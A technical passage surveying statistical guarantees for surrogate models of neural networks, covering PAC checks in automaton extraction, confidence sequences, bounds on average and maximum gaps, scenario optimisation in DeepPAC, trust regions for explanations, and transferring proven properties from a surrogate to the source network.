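Programs that learn automata revise their surrogate many times, and the number of revisions isn't known in advance. L*, the algorithm that Weiss and colleagues used, requires a check of whether each proposed automaton is correct, and an exact check is generally out of reach for neural networks. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves that no algorithm can always decide whether a weighted automaton, which assigns a number to each string, is equivalent to a recurrent language model with one hidden layer of a common type. The proof uses networks that compute with exact fractions of any length and can therefore simulate any computer program, so it doesn't strictly apply to real hardware, which rounds its numbers. But the paper also shows that even over a finite set of strings the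 problem is EXP-hard, meaning that any general method takes exponential time in the worst case.

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, replaced the exact answer with random testing. At the i-th proposal, the tester draws up to q_i fresh strings from D and runs the network and the proposed automaton on each. The first disagreement goes back to the learner as a counterexample, and the learner proposes a new automaton. If all q_i strings agree, the procedure stops and returns the proposal. The number of strings is

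q_i = (ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)/ε.

With this choice, a proposal whose disagreement rate is above ε passes the i-th check with probability at most e^(−ε q_i) = δ/2^i. Over all possible checks, these probabilities add up to δ(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = δ. The chance of ever accepting such a proposal is therefore at most δ, however many proposals the learner makes.

The shares don't have to halve each time. Any series that adds up to 1 will do, and 1/(i(i + 1)) is cheaper for long runs. For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the two schedules need these numbers of strings:

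| Check i | Share of δ under halving | Strings, halving | Strings, shares of 1/(i(i + 1)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 369 | 369 |
| 2 | 1.25% | 439 | 479 |
| 5 | 0.16% | 647 | 640 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 993 | 770 |
| 100 | almost 0 | 7,232 | 1,222 |

A failed check usually uses far fewer strings than the table suggests, because it stops at the first disagreement. If an early proposal disagrees with the network on one string in ten, the check ends after about ten strings. L* adds at least one state after every counterexample, so if the network behaves exactly like some automaton with ten states, L* needs at most ten checks. There is no such limit if the network matches no finite automaton.

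The guarantee also allows an automaton to be wrong about rare strings. Angluin illustrates this with a target that accepts exactly one binary string of length n. Identifying that string can take 2^n − 1 proposals, but a learner that needs only a PAC guarantee draws a number of samples proportional to n. If none of them is the accepted string, it guesses any string it hasn't seen. The guess is probably wrong, but both strings are so rare under D that the disagreement rate is still below ε. An automaton extracted this way could reject a password that the network accepts.

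*PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis* (2015) uses the same substitute to learn automata that describe computer programs, where exact equivalence can also be undecidable. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences (Technical Report)* (2025) tolerates some disagreements. It extracts automata that can store numbers in a few registers, and each validation phase draws

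ln(1/δ)/(2γ²)

inputs, where γ is the allowed gap between the agreement that the tester asks for and the agreement that the result guarantees. With a target of 99%, a γ of 1% and 95% confidence, the phase takes 14,979 inputs, accepts up to 149 disagreements and guarantees an agreement of at least 98%. The exact binomial bound on the same count is stronger: it limits the disagreement rate to about 1.1% instead of 2%.

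The lemma behind this guarantee covers one validation phase, but the procedure can run several, using the disagreements from each failed phase to build the next candidate. With a 5% risk at each phase, the union bound limits the total risk over ten phases only to 50%. Halving the allowed risk at each phase, as Angluin does, would keep the total within 5%, but the tenth phase would then need about 49,600 inputs.

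### Watching the count as it grows

A tester may also run f and g side by side, check the count after every input and stop when the bound is low enough. The bound stays valid if the tester ends the test for good at the first disagreement. The clean-test bound falls below the true rate p only after about 3/p agreements, and a surrogate with rate p gets that far without a disagreement only 5% of the time. Checking the count earlier or more often doesn't change that probability.

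A tester who continues after a disagreement can raise the chance of wrongly passing a surrogate. Tests of 299, 473 and 628 inputs, allowing zero, one and two disagreements respectively, each wrongly pass a surrogate with a 1% disagreement rate at most 5% of the time. A tester who tries them in turn on one growing record passes it 9.3% of the time, and adding further stopping points raises the figure again. Pace and Salvan (2020) show in *Likelihood, Replicability and Robbins' Confidence Sequences* that a researcher who keeps adding data and recomputing the usual confidence interval for the mean of a normal distribution is certain to eventually obtain two intervals that don't overlap.

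A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size n, that all contain the true rate p with probability at least 1 − δ. Chang proves that if a tester stops as soon as the whole interval lies below ε and declares that p is below ε, the probability of a false declaration is at most δ. The declaration can be false only if some interval in the series does not contain p, so the bound holds whatever made the tester stop.

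Pace and Salvan explain a construction that Herbert Robbins published in 1970. The tester first chooses a weight function over the possible rates. After each input, the interval keeps every rate p for which

probability of the data at rate p ≥ δ × weighted average of that probability over all rates.

With δ = 0.05, the interval excludes the true rate only if the weighted average divided by the probability at the true rate goes above 20. This ratio starts at 1 and behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

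If the weight function is uniform, the average probability of finding exactly k disagreements in n tests is 1/(n + 1) for every k. The rule then keeps each p at which the binomial probability of exactly k disagreements is at least δ/(n + 1). For a clean record, the upper end is approximately

(ln(n + 1) + ln(1/δ))/n.

| Disagreements in 1,000 tests | 95% bound, n fixed in advance | 95% bound, valid at every n |
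|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 0.99% |
| 2 | 0.63% | 1.45% |
| 10 | 1.69% | 2.79% |

Checking the results as they arrive loosens the bound most for good surrogates, partly because the uniform weight function puts most of its weight on disagreement rates much higher than a good surrogate is expected to have. Any positive weight function gives a valid confidence sequence, so the tester can favour low rates. With weights proportional to (1 − p)^999, which concentrate on rates of around 0.1%, the upper bound after 10,000 tests without a disagreement is 0.054%, compared with 0.122% for uniform weights and 0.030% for a test of fixed length. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) includes a one-sided version for yes-or-no data, which suits a tester who only needs an upper bound.

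Pace and Salvan point out that these intervals do not depend on the stopping rule and remain valid even when it is unknown. A reader can therefore use a published bound of this kind without checking whether the laboratory stopped testing when the results looked favorable. But the sequence of intervals is valid only for a surrogate that stays unchanged. After a revision, the tester has to start a new sequence with its own share of δ, as in Angluin's scheme.

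### Tree automata from a transformer

da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, apply Angluin's check to languages with nesting, such as balanced brackets or arithmetic expressions. An ordinary finite automaton can follow nesting only to a fixed depth, so they extract a grammar by way of a tree automaton, which reads a string as a tree of matched pairs. An earlier method for recurrent networks checked each proposal by searching the network's internal states. Angluin's check needs only the network's accept or reject decisions, so it also works on transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

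The experiments covered 18 targets: 15 nested languages from the earlier work, two artificial languages designed to break the nesting rules, and one transformer trained to recognise balanced brackets. The checks draw trees uniformly at random. For the 17 artificial targets, ε and δ were both 0.5%, so the first check takes 1,199 trees. For the transformer, which is slower to run, both were 5%, so 74 trees are enough.

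The guarantee depends on what the learner counts as the target's answer. The earlier method, which da Silva and Yovine call "gated", answers "reject" for every tree that doesn't encode a properly nested string, without running the network. A check that finds no disagreements then bounds the disagreement between the automaton and this filtered version of the network. The filter hides any unbalanced strings that the network accepts. To measure this effect, da Silva and Yovine added a detector that runs the network on every unbalanced string the learner queries.

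The grammar that the gated procedure extracted from the transformer has two rules and describes exactly the language of balanced brackets. In the same run, the transformer accepted 33 of the 78 unbalanced strings that the detector tried. An auditor reading only the grammar would have seen the language that the network's trainers intended and missed these errors.

When da Silva and Yovine let the learner see the transformer's real answers on unbalanced strings, the automaton grew from 2 states to 53, and the transformer accepted 9,535 of 12,001 such strings (79%). In the other run, the same transformer accepted 42%. Neither rate is an estimate of how often it accepts unbalanced strings, because the learner chose the strings by following up counterexamples it had already found, rather than drawing them from a fixed distribution. Da Silva and Yovine warn that these counts give no PAC bound on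 the rate, and say that a bound requires a separate sampler that draws unbalanced strings from a fixed distribution, independently of the learner's progress.

The warning also applies to searches that find no errors. In the 15 nested languages, none of 24,228 unbalanced strings was accepted, and the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.012% on the acceptance rate. That bound holds here because these languages reject every unbalanced string by definition. If a neural network rejected all these strings, that would show only that the learner's questions found no error. A single accepted string, however, would prove that the network doesn't follow the nesting rules.

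### Checks that use the network's internal states

Weiss and colleagues avoided random testing because it is slow to find counterexamples when the automaton is already close to the network. They compared it with their own method on two recurrent networks trained on balanced brackets mixed with the letters a to z. Their teacher used a coarse model of the network's internal states, and the random-testing teacher drew up to 1,000 random strings of each length. Both teachers had 400 seconds.

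| Network | Way of finding counterexamples | Nesting depth learned | Agreement with the network on training strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Internal states | 8 | 99.98% |
| GRU | Random strings | 2 | 87.12% |
| LSTM | Internal states | 8 | 99.98% |
| LSTM | Random strings | 3 | 94.19% |

On the GRU, a common type of recurrent network, the search through internal states found ten counterexamples, each in at most 11 seconds. Random testing found two, and the second took 33 seconds. A uniformly random string of six symbols from this 28-symbol alphabet is "((()))" about once in 482 million draws, so random strings almost never test deep nesting. An automaton that handles only two levels would therefore pass Angluin's check on uniformly random strings, and the certificate would be correct for that distribution.

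The search through internal states has no confidence parameter δ, and a match with the coarse model gives no guarantee about the network. Weiss and colleagues report that in another of their experiments, the procedure accepted a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly.

Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, adapted the method to small transformers and found a similar failure. For several simple languages, the procedure recovered the intended machine in all three runs. However, transformers trained to track whether a string contains an odd number of ones failed on strings longer than those in training. Two of the three extractions from these transformers still finished within a quarter of a second, as if the check had succeeded. On the last ten positions of strings of length 100, the extracted machines matched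 the transformers' answers 49.6% of the time on average, which is about chance level.

An engineer can combine the two kinds of check by searching the network's internal states for counterexamples, as long and as adaptively as they like, and then testing the surviving automaton on a fresh random sample. Only the random checks use up any of δ, so i in Angluin's formula counts only those. If the search has removed most errors, the first random check is likely to pass, and it takes 369 strings for ε = 1%.

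The W-method, used to test hardware and software, can prove exact equivalence with a finite number of tests and no probability involved. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) traces it to Chow and Vasilevskii. The method builds a set of test strings from an automaton, and any black box that passes them all must behave identically to the automaton on every input, provided it has no more states than the automaton. The number of tests grows only polynomially with the automaton's number of states. The limit on states makes the method hard to apply to neural networks. A recurrent network that stores 50 numbers of 32 bits each could have up to 2^1600 states, and passing the tests doesn't show that it uses only a few of them.

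## Bounds on the size of the error instead of its frequency

Counting disagreements works well for trees and automata, but it loses information about surrogates that output numbers. If the source network gives its top token a probability of 50.1% and the surrogate gives it 49.9%, the leading-token rule may count these nearly identical outputs as a disagreement. If the network gives the token 95% and the surrogate gives it 40%, the outputs still count as an agreement as long as that token is also the surrogate's top token. An engineer who wants to predict the network's probabilities needs to know how large the errors are.

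The gap z(x) measures the size of the error on an input x. One common choice is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when no output has positive probability under both models. A tester can use n measured gaps to bound the average gap over the test distribution D, or to find a value that the gap stays below on nearly all inputs.

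### The average gap

Suppose that every gap lies between 0 and 1 and that n independent test inputs have an average gap of q. Hoeffding's bound also limits the true average gap μ, with q in place of the observed disagreement rate k/n. With 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence, it lies 1.2 percentage points above q, even if every observed gap is zero. The Chernoff bound, also called the kl-inverse bound, is tighter. It uses the function

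kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

which measures how far an observed average q lies from a possible true average p. The bound is the largest p for which kl(q, p) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n. When q is zero, kl(0, p) = −ln(1 − p), and solving for p gives 1 − δ^(1/n). This is the exact binomial bound for a clean test, 0.03% for 10,000 inputs.

| Average gap in 10,000 tests | Hoeffding, 95% | Chernoff, 95% |
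|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.22% | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 1.32% | 0.20% |
| 1% | 2.22% | 1.26% |
| 10% | 11.22% | 10.75% |
| 50% | 51.22% | 51.22% |

A formula for coin flips works for graded gaps because, for a given average, gaps that are always 0 or 1 are the hardest case. Suppose every observed gap is zero. No gap exceeds 1, so an average of μ requires a nonzero gap on at least a share μ of inputs, and the chance that n sampled inputs all have zero gap is at most (1 − μ)^n. For other values of q, the proof replaces each gap z with a coin flip that gives 1 with probability z. This keeps the average the same and never lowers the average of e^(tz) for any t, which Chernoff's argument uses to bound the chance of a misleadingly low sample.

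Bazinet and colleagues apply this bound to the sum of the absolute differences between two models' class probabilities. The sum can reach 2, so they halve it before using the formula and double the result.

The Chernoff bound is wasteful when the gaps are all similar, because it allows for as much variation as coin flips would have. A tester can use the observed variation instead, but *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) warns that putting the sample variance into a formula meant for the true variance doesn't always give a valid interval. The empirical Bernstein bound adds a correction. In the version by Maurer and Pontil, with sample variance V, it is

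μ ≤ q + √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

If 10,000 gaps average 10% with a standard deviation of 2%, the empirical Bernstein bound on the mean gap is 10.14% at 95% confidence, compared with 10.75% for the Chernoff bound. If all the gaps are zero, the empirical Bernstein bound is 0.086%, nearly three times the Chernoff bound, because it includes a correction term that does not depend on the variance.

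### Gaps with no maximum

KL divergence, the most common measure for replacement models, grows without bound as the surrogate's probability for a token that the network favours approaches zero. No procedure can compute a valid upper bound on the average of an unbounded measure from test results alone.

Suppose the KL divergence is 5 million on one input in a million and zero on the rest. The average is 5, but a test of 10,000 inputs finds only zeros 99% of the time. If the rare value is 5 billion instead, the average is 5,000 and the test finds only zeros just as often. So for any finite bound that a procedure returns after 10,000 zeros, there is a surrogate with a higher average that would almost always produce the same zeros. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) uses the general form of this construction, in which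 a variable equals v/τ with probability τ and 0 otherwise, so its average is v however small τ is.

The same argument applies when the observed gaps aren't zero. Changing a surrogate on one input in a million can raise its average gap by any amount while leaving most test results unchanged. A valid 95% procedure must therefore return an infinite bound in at least 95% of tests, for every surrogate.

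*The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956) proves the general theorem. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) restates it for any family of distributions with finite averages in which every real number is the average of some member and every mixture of members is also a member. No test can reliably tell which of two given numbers is the average, even if the tester knows it is one of them. This also holds for procedures that make random choices or decide during sampling when to stop. Gaps are never negative, so they don't meet the condition that every real number is a possible average, but the possibility of a rare huge value still rules out an upper bound on the average gap.

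Lower bounds are still possible, because a rare huge gap that the sample misses can only raise the average. Budde and colleagues built a procedure that computes such a bound without knowing the maximum. They tested it on 44 benchmark problems in statistical model checking, which estimates properties of a system by simulating it many times. On average, each tenfold increase in simulations cut the distance between the bound and the true value by a factor of 2.6. A tester can therefore compute a lower bound on a surrogate's average KL divergence, but needs an assumption to compute an upper bound.

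Many reports instead use the normal formula, which returns a finite interval for any data. Budde and colleagues tested it on the same 44 problems, computing 5,000 separate 95% intervals per problem, each from 1,000 simulations. On ten problems, the intervals contained the true value significantly less than 95% of the time, and in the worst case 90.8% of the time. A variant that keeps sampling until the normal interval is narrow enough did worse, with coverage as low as 72.3%. Hoeffding's interval never fell short. These problems did not deliberately include rare, huge values, so the normal interval's coverage could be much lower for a surrogate with occasional large errors.

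### Clipping and other assumptions

The usual way to get a bound is to clip the gap, counting any value above a cap B as B. The tester divides the clipped gaps by B, applies the Chernoff bound and multiplies the result by B. If all n sampled gaps are zero, the 95% bound on the average clipped gap is about 3B/n. For n = 10,000, this is 0.0003 when B = 1 and 0.03 when B = 100. A higher cap ignores less of the error but raises the bound in proportion.

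A clipped average also leaves out the size of the errors above the cap B. The tester can count how often the gap exceeds B and put a binomial bound on that frequency, but the average excess remains unknown. If one input in 100,000 has a gap of 1,000, it adds 0.01 to the true average but only 0.0001 to an average clipped at 10.

Changing the models can have the same effect as clipping. Cross-entropy loss, which is −ln of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, has no maximum. Bazinet and colleagues cap it at 9.21 for ten classes by smoothing the output so that no class gets a probability below about 1 in 10,000. The same method would cap the KL divergence from a language model with a 50,000-token vocabulary at about 17.7 if the surrogate mixed 0.1% of a uniform distribution into its output. The 95% bound after 10,000 tests would then be at least 0.005, and it would hold only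 for the smoothed surrogate.

Bounding the difference in probabilities and converting it to a difference in loss avoids the cap, but Bazinet and colleagues report that for cross-entropy the resulting bounds are usually too large to be informative. The loss −ln s has slope −1/s, where s is the probability, so near the smallest allowed probability, a change of 0.0001 in s can change the loss by about 1.

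A tester can also assume a limit on the variation of the gaps instead of on their size. *Can we have it all* (2025) builds confidence intervals by restricting the distribution's moments, which are averages of powers of the variable. For example, suppose the average squared gap is at most M. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the average gap to √(M × share of nonzero gaps). If 10,000 tested inputs all have zero gap, that share is at most 0.03%, so with M = 1 the average gap is at most 1.7%. The test can't confirm that M is correct, because it is likely to miss the rare inputs that would violate the assumption.

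### The largest gap seen

A tester who gives up on the average can still use the largest gap in the sample, z_max. For a surrogate fixed before the draw, consider the inputs with the largest gaps, making up a share ε of D. If more than a share ε of all inputs have gaps above z_max, then none of the n test inputs came from this group, and the chance of that is at most

(1 − ε)^n.

This is the formula for a test with no observed disagreements, so the rule of three applies. If the largest KL divergence among 10,000 independent passages is 0.8, then with 95% confidence at most 0.03% of passages from the same source have a KL divergence above 0.8.

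The bound holds even for gaps with no maximum because it limits only how many inputs exceed z_max, not by how much. The threshold can also come from the data without weakening the bound. To bound the share of gaps above 0.8 by counting, a tester would have to choose 0.8 before seeing the results or correct for the choice with a union bound.

One unusual input can make z_max too large to be useful. The tester can set aside the ten largest gaps and use the eleventh instead. The share of inputs with a gap above the eleventh has the same upper bound as the disagreement rate after ten observed disagreements, which is 0.17% for 10,000 tests. The tester should choose how many gaps to set aside before looking at them.

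### Scenario optimisation

If the engineer fits the surrogate to the same inputs, the largest gap in the sample is too low. Scenario optimisation, a method from the design of control systems, corrects for this when the fit is a convex problem, meaning roughly that it has no false minima in which a search could get stuck. The engineer chooses the surrogate's coefficients and a margin λ, making λ as small as possible while keeping every sampled gap at or below it. If this involves m adjustable numbers, including λ, then with confidence 1 − δ at most a share ε of new inputs have gaps above λ, provided that

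ε ≥ (2/n)(ln(1/δ) + m).

Each adjustable number therefore requires another 2/ε samples. This is because only a few samples determine the fit. For example, three points generally determine the straight line whose largest error is as small as possible, because the fit has three adjustable numbers, which are the line's slope, its height and the error margin. Removing any other point does not change the fit, so the remaining points act almost like a fresh test.

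Campi and Garatti proved a sharper version in 2008. When m numbers are fitted, the chance that the error exceeds the margin on more than a share ε of inputs is at most the chance of seeing m − 1 or fewer disagreements in n tests when the disagreement rate is ε. Fitting m numbers therefore gives the same bound as finding m − 1 disagreements with a surrogate fixed in advance. For the straight line, m = 3, so the 95% bound is 6.3/n, the same as for two disagreements. With m = 1, the formula reduces to (1 − ε)^n.

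This method suits small surrogates. With a million weights and ε = 1%, the formula above requires at least 200 million samples. The theorem also wouldn't apply to a transcoder, even with enough data, because training one is not a convex problem.

### DeepPAC

*Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses scenario optimisation to study whether small changes to an image can change a classifier's answer. Its tool, DeepPAC, builds a surrogate that is accurate only near one image, where each pixel differs from the original by at most a radius r. For every rival class, DeepPAC approximates the rival's score minus the correct class's score by an affine function, a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The classifier keeps its answer as long as all these differences are negative.

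DeepPAC samples images uniformly from the region, runs the network on them and fits the affine functions by linear programming, minimising the largest gap λ. It then finds the highest value that the affine functions reach anywhere in the region, which is easy to do by setting each pixel to whichever end of its range raises the sum. If that value plus λ is negative, DeepPAC reports the network as robust there.

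Li and colleagues work through a tiny network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1. The surrogate has three coefficients, so m = 4 with the margin. For ε = 1% and δ = 0.1%, the formula requires 2,182 samples, while the 2008 result would require about 1,300. The fit gives

−22.405 + 2.800x₁ − 9.095x₂, with λ = 9.821.

The highest value is −10.510, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. Adding λ gives −0.689, so the network passes narrowly.

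The number of coefficients becomes a problem for real images. With d pixels and C classes, m = (d + 1)(C − 1) + 1. MNIST's images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels and ten classes, so m is 7,066, and a tolerance of 1% would require about 1.4 million samples. Even at ε = 40%, the linear program had more than 630,000 constraints and ran out of memory at 10 gigabytes.

DeepPAC therefore fits the surrogate in stages. It treats the rival classes separately, fits all the coefficients roughly, and then refits only the most important ones. On large images it starts with blocks of pixels and splits the important blocks. Finally, it draws fresh samples and measures λ again for the finished surrogate. Only λ can change in this last step, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how the earlier stages were done. Li and colleagues use the formula with m = 1, which requires 1,582 samples for ε = 1% and δ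 = 0.1%. The rule for the largest gap requires only 688.

The DeepPAC paper compares its tool with three others on 12 MNIST networks. ERAN, a formal verifier, proves that a network's answer can't change within some radius of an image, and PGD, an attack, searches for a nearby image that changes it, so the true radius lies between their results. DeepPAC's radius was usually between them too. PROVERO, which tests random images from the region and checks whether the label changes, usually reported a radius above 100 on a 255-step brightness scale, although PGD had already found misclassified images at smaller radii.

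PROVERO's results can be statistically correct but misleading. Suppose that all 784 pixels affect a score equally, and that moving one pixel by r changes the score by one unit. Moving every pixel by r in the harmful direction then changes the score by 784 units. Random changes of up to r mostly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of only about 16 units, and even a five-standard-deviation change is about a tenth of the worst case. Random sampling therefore almost never reaches the corner of the region where the network fails, whereas the affine surrogate predicts the score there directly.

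That prediction is also the part of the result with no statistical guarantee. Under the bound, the surrogate is within λ of the network on 99% of random images from the region, which implies that the network keeps its answer on at least 99% of them. Testing 688 random images and finding no label change would prove the same thing. DeepPAC is stricter because it also requires the surrogate to pass at the corners, where its accuracy can't be checked by random sampling. The agreement with ERAN and PGD is evidence that the surrogate is often accurate there.

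DeepPAC also runs on networks that are too large for formal verification. On ImageNet photographs, with a radius of 4 out of 255 and ten classes, it certified 30 of 50 images for one network and 29 for another, in under half an hour each. PGD found a misclassified perturbation for only one image per network, so it is unknown whether the networks are robust on most of the uncertified images. With all 1,000 classes, DeepPAC certified ten of 50 images for the first network and six for the second. This version fits a single surrogate to the highest rival score, which an affine function approximates less well. Each run used 121,600 samples, while PROVERO needed more than 720,000 per image on other ImageNet networks.

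A failed certificate can also help find an adversarial example. Li and colleagues applied DeepPAC to a commercial image-recognition service, using a photograph of a dandelion and a perturbation radius of 5 out of 255. The check failed, and the image that the surrogate predicted to be worst made the service rank "sky" first.

### Regions in which an explanation holds

DeepPAC measures the surrogate's largest error in a fixed region. In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) instead set a limit on the error and look for the largest region where the surrogate stays within that limit. Their surrogates are local explanations, such as those from the tools LIME and SHAP, which describe a model's decision on one input by giving each feature a weight. Engineers often apply such an explanation to similar inputs without knowing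 how far from the original input it stays accurate.

Fidelity here is a graded measure, equal to 1 − |f(x) − g(x)| on an input x, where f is the model and g is the explanation. With the threshold of 0.75 that Dhurandhar and colleagues use in their main experiments, the two outputs may differ by at most 0.25. Their algorithm queries up to Q points in a cube around the original input. If every queried point meets the threshold, it tries a larger cube. If one fails, it tries a size between the failed cube and the last one that passed. After ten rounds it returns the largest cube that passed.

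They compare three ways of choosing the points: uniformly at random, in clusters around random centres, and in clusters that concentrate on the centres with the lowest fidelity found so far. For uniform sampling, the chance that the lowest fidelity seen is within t of the true minimum is at least

1 − e^(−Q F),

where F is the share of the region whose fidelity is within t of the minimum. This is the chance that at least one of Q samples falls in that share. Because F is unknown and can be extremely small, Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it by fitting a smooth curve to the sampled fidelities. The resulting probability is therefore an extrapolation and can be wrong if the region contains a small pocket of low fidelity.

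In one synthetic test, the share is tiny. The model and the explanation are both simple linear functions near the starting point, and the true half-width of the largest acceptable cube is 1/d in d dimensions. With ten dimensions and Q = 10,000, uniform sampling returned the correct answer, 0.1, averaged over ten runs, while random clusters returned 0.117. Not every point in a cube of half-width 0.117 meets the fidelity threshold of 0.75, but the points that fall below it lie near two opposite corners and make up only about one in 44 million.

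A tester doesn't need F if it is enough for nearly all points in the cube to reach the threshold. With uniform sampling and 10,000 fresh points in every round, the union bound over ten rounds guarantees at 95% confidence that at most 0.053% of the final cube falls below the threshold. The clustered strategies are better at finding failures, but this guarantee doesn't cover them because their points aren't a uniform sample.

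If the model's output changes by at most L per unit of distance, points close enough to the original input need no queries. Suppose that the explanation matches the model exactly at that input and that its weight vector has length a. At distance r the two outputs can then differ by at most r(a + L), so they cannot differ by 0.25 at any distance below 0.25/(a + L). This holds for every point in that range, with no confidence parameter, but the tester has to know L.

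On image and tabular data, LIME's regions were usually much wider than SHAP's. An engineer can reuse an explanation for more inputs when its region is wider. On HELOC, a dataset of credit applications, Dhurandhar and colleagues explained the whole dataset with less than 20% of the queries that LIME would need to explain every example separately. But width alone doesn't make an explanation informative, since a constant function also has a wide region wherever the model's output barely changes.

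## What a disagreement bound says about the source network's own behaviour

A bound on the disagreement rate lets engineers apply conclusions about the surrogate to the source network, allowing for inputs on which the two differ. For example, if the surrogate never approves a certain kind of loan, the bound also limits how often the source network does. But if engineers can check the source network's outputs directly, the surrogate adds nothing to the guarantee.

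### The transfer inequality

Call an output bad if it breaks some rule that the engineer cares about, and suppose that f gives a bad output on some input. If g gives the same output, then g's output is bad too. If g gives a different output, f and g disagree. By the union bound,

P(f is bad) ≤ P(g is bad) + P(f ≠ g).

Swapping f and g in the argument gives a lower limit: P(f is bad) is at least P(g is bad) − P(f ≠ g).

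Suppose an engineer distils a loan-approval network into a decision tree with 16 leaves. The engineer reads every leaf and proves that the tree never approves an applicant without income, so P(g is bad) is zero. The tree and the network then agree on all 10,000 test applications, which bounds P(f ≠ g) at 0.03% with 95% confidence. With the same confidence, the network approves an applicant without income in at most 0.03% of applications from D.

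The proof covers the tree on every input. For the network, the disagreement bound limits only how often the proven property fails across all applications. If 0.02% of applicants have no income, the network could approve every one of them without exceeding the bound. The 10,000 test applications would contain about two such applicants on average, with a 14% chance of containing none.

The inequality also requires that any two outputs that count as agreeing are either both bad or both acceptable. The leading-token rule doesn't guarantee this if "bad" refers to a whole answer, because two answers can start with the same token and end differently. For numerical outputs, the engineer needs a margin between the surrogate's scores and the threshold for a bad output. For example, if the surrogate's score never exceeds 0.8, and the gap between the models exceeds 0.1 on at most 0.03% of inputs, then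 the network's score exceeds 0.9 on at most 0.03% of inputs.

For current replacement models, the disagreement term can be too large for the inequality to be useful. Ameisen and colleagues reported 50% agreement, a figure that Barez and colleagues still cite. At that rate, even if the replacement were proven never to rank a harmful token first, the original could do so on about half of the prompts.

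### Testing the source network directly

The engineer already ran the network on all 10,000 applications to compare it with the tree, so they can count how often it approved an applicant without income. The tree never does this, so each such approval is also a disagreement, and there are at most k such approvals. The exact binomial bound rises with the count, so the direct test never gives a higher bound than the comparison with the tree. If the models never disagree, both bounds are about 3/n. If they disagree on ten applications, and none of the ten is an approval without income, the direct bound is still 0.03%, while the bound through the tree is 0.17%.

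*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) compares direct testing with methods that use a surrogate, on networks that accept or reject strings. The rule each network must follow is written as an automaton, and the network must reject every string that the automaton rejects. For a network that recognises XML documents, the rule might be that a matching closing tag follows every opening tag. A direct test runs the network on random strings and looks for one that the network accepts but the automaton rejects.

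Their own method uses L* to extract a second automaton from the network, which a program can check against the rule exactly, for all strings. If the extracted automaton accepts a forbidden string, the program runs the network on that string. If the network accepts it too, the program has found a real error. Otherwise, the program gives the string to L* as a counterexample. Once the automaton obeys the rule, the program compares it with the network on random strings. Only strings that the network accepts and the automaton rejects matter, because the rule allows every string that the automaton accepts.

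The method found misclassified strings faster than random testing did. It also often turned one error into a family of errors, because a loop in the automaton corresponds to a part of the string that can repeat any number of times. A surrogate can therefore be very useful for finding errors, and the engineer needs no bound on disagreement to confirm them, because a single run of the network confirms each one. If the search finds nothing, the guarantee again depends on the random comparison.

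For direct testing, Khmelnitsky and colleagues prescribe ln(2/ε)/(2γ²) random strings, where γ is their confidence parameter. This appears to swap ε and γ in Hoeffding's formula. The swap makes no difference when the two are equal, but it matters when the tolerance ε is small. With ε = 0.01% and γ = 5%, their formula gives 1,981 strings, and a network that breaks the rule on slightly more than 0.01% of strings would pass that test 82% of the time. The clean-test formula requires 29,956 strings for the same ε and γ.

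A surrogate that takes little compute to run can also sharpen an estimate when bad outputs are common, though not when their rate is near zero. Suppose a network breaks some rule on about 30% of inputs. A test of 1,000 inputs estimates that rate with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. If the surrogate disagrees with the network on only 1% of inputs, the engineer can measure the surrogate's rate on a million inputs, then add the difference between the two rates, estimated from the 1,000 runs of the network. That difference comes only from inputs on which the models disagree, so its standard error is at most about 0.3 points.

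### Certifying accuracy without fresh labels

A direct test requires someone to judge whether each output is bad. If "bad" means "wrong", this takes a correct answer for every test input, and for medical scans a specialist may have to supply it. Comparing f with g takes only unlabelled inputs, which are often plentiful. Bazinet and colleagues apply the transfer inequality to wrong answers and replace the unknown disagreement rate with the exact binomial bound. If f and g disagree on k of n fresh unlabelled inputs, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

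error rate of f ≤ error rate of g + U(k).

Bounding g's error rate still requires labels, but they can be the ones that trained f. Those labels are no longer a fair test of f, which may have memorised them, and f is too large for its description length to give a useful bound. A surrogate that depends on the labels in a more limited way can have a certified error rate on the same data. Bazinet and colleagues tried three kinds of surrogate for two image classifiers, a network that classifies MNIST's handwritten digits and a ResNet18 that sorts CIFAR10's small colour photographs into ten classes.

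In sample compression, the surrogate is a network trained on part of the labelled data and tested on the rest. If the engineer picks the training part at random, the exact binomial bound applies to the remaining examples without correction. If an algorithm picks the most useful examples after looking at all of them, the general bound has to cover every subset it could have picked. For a subset of 3,600 out of 36,000 CIFAR10 images, this correction alone gives a bound of about 30%, even if the surrogate makes no mistakes on the other 32,400. Pick-To-Learn, which also selects its own training examples, has a tighter bound designed for it.

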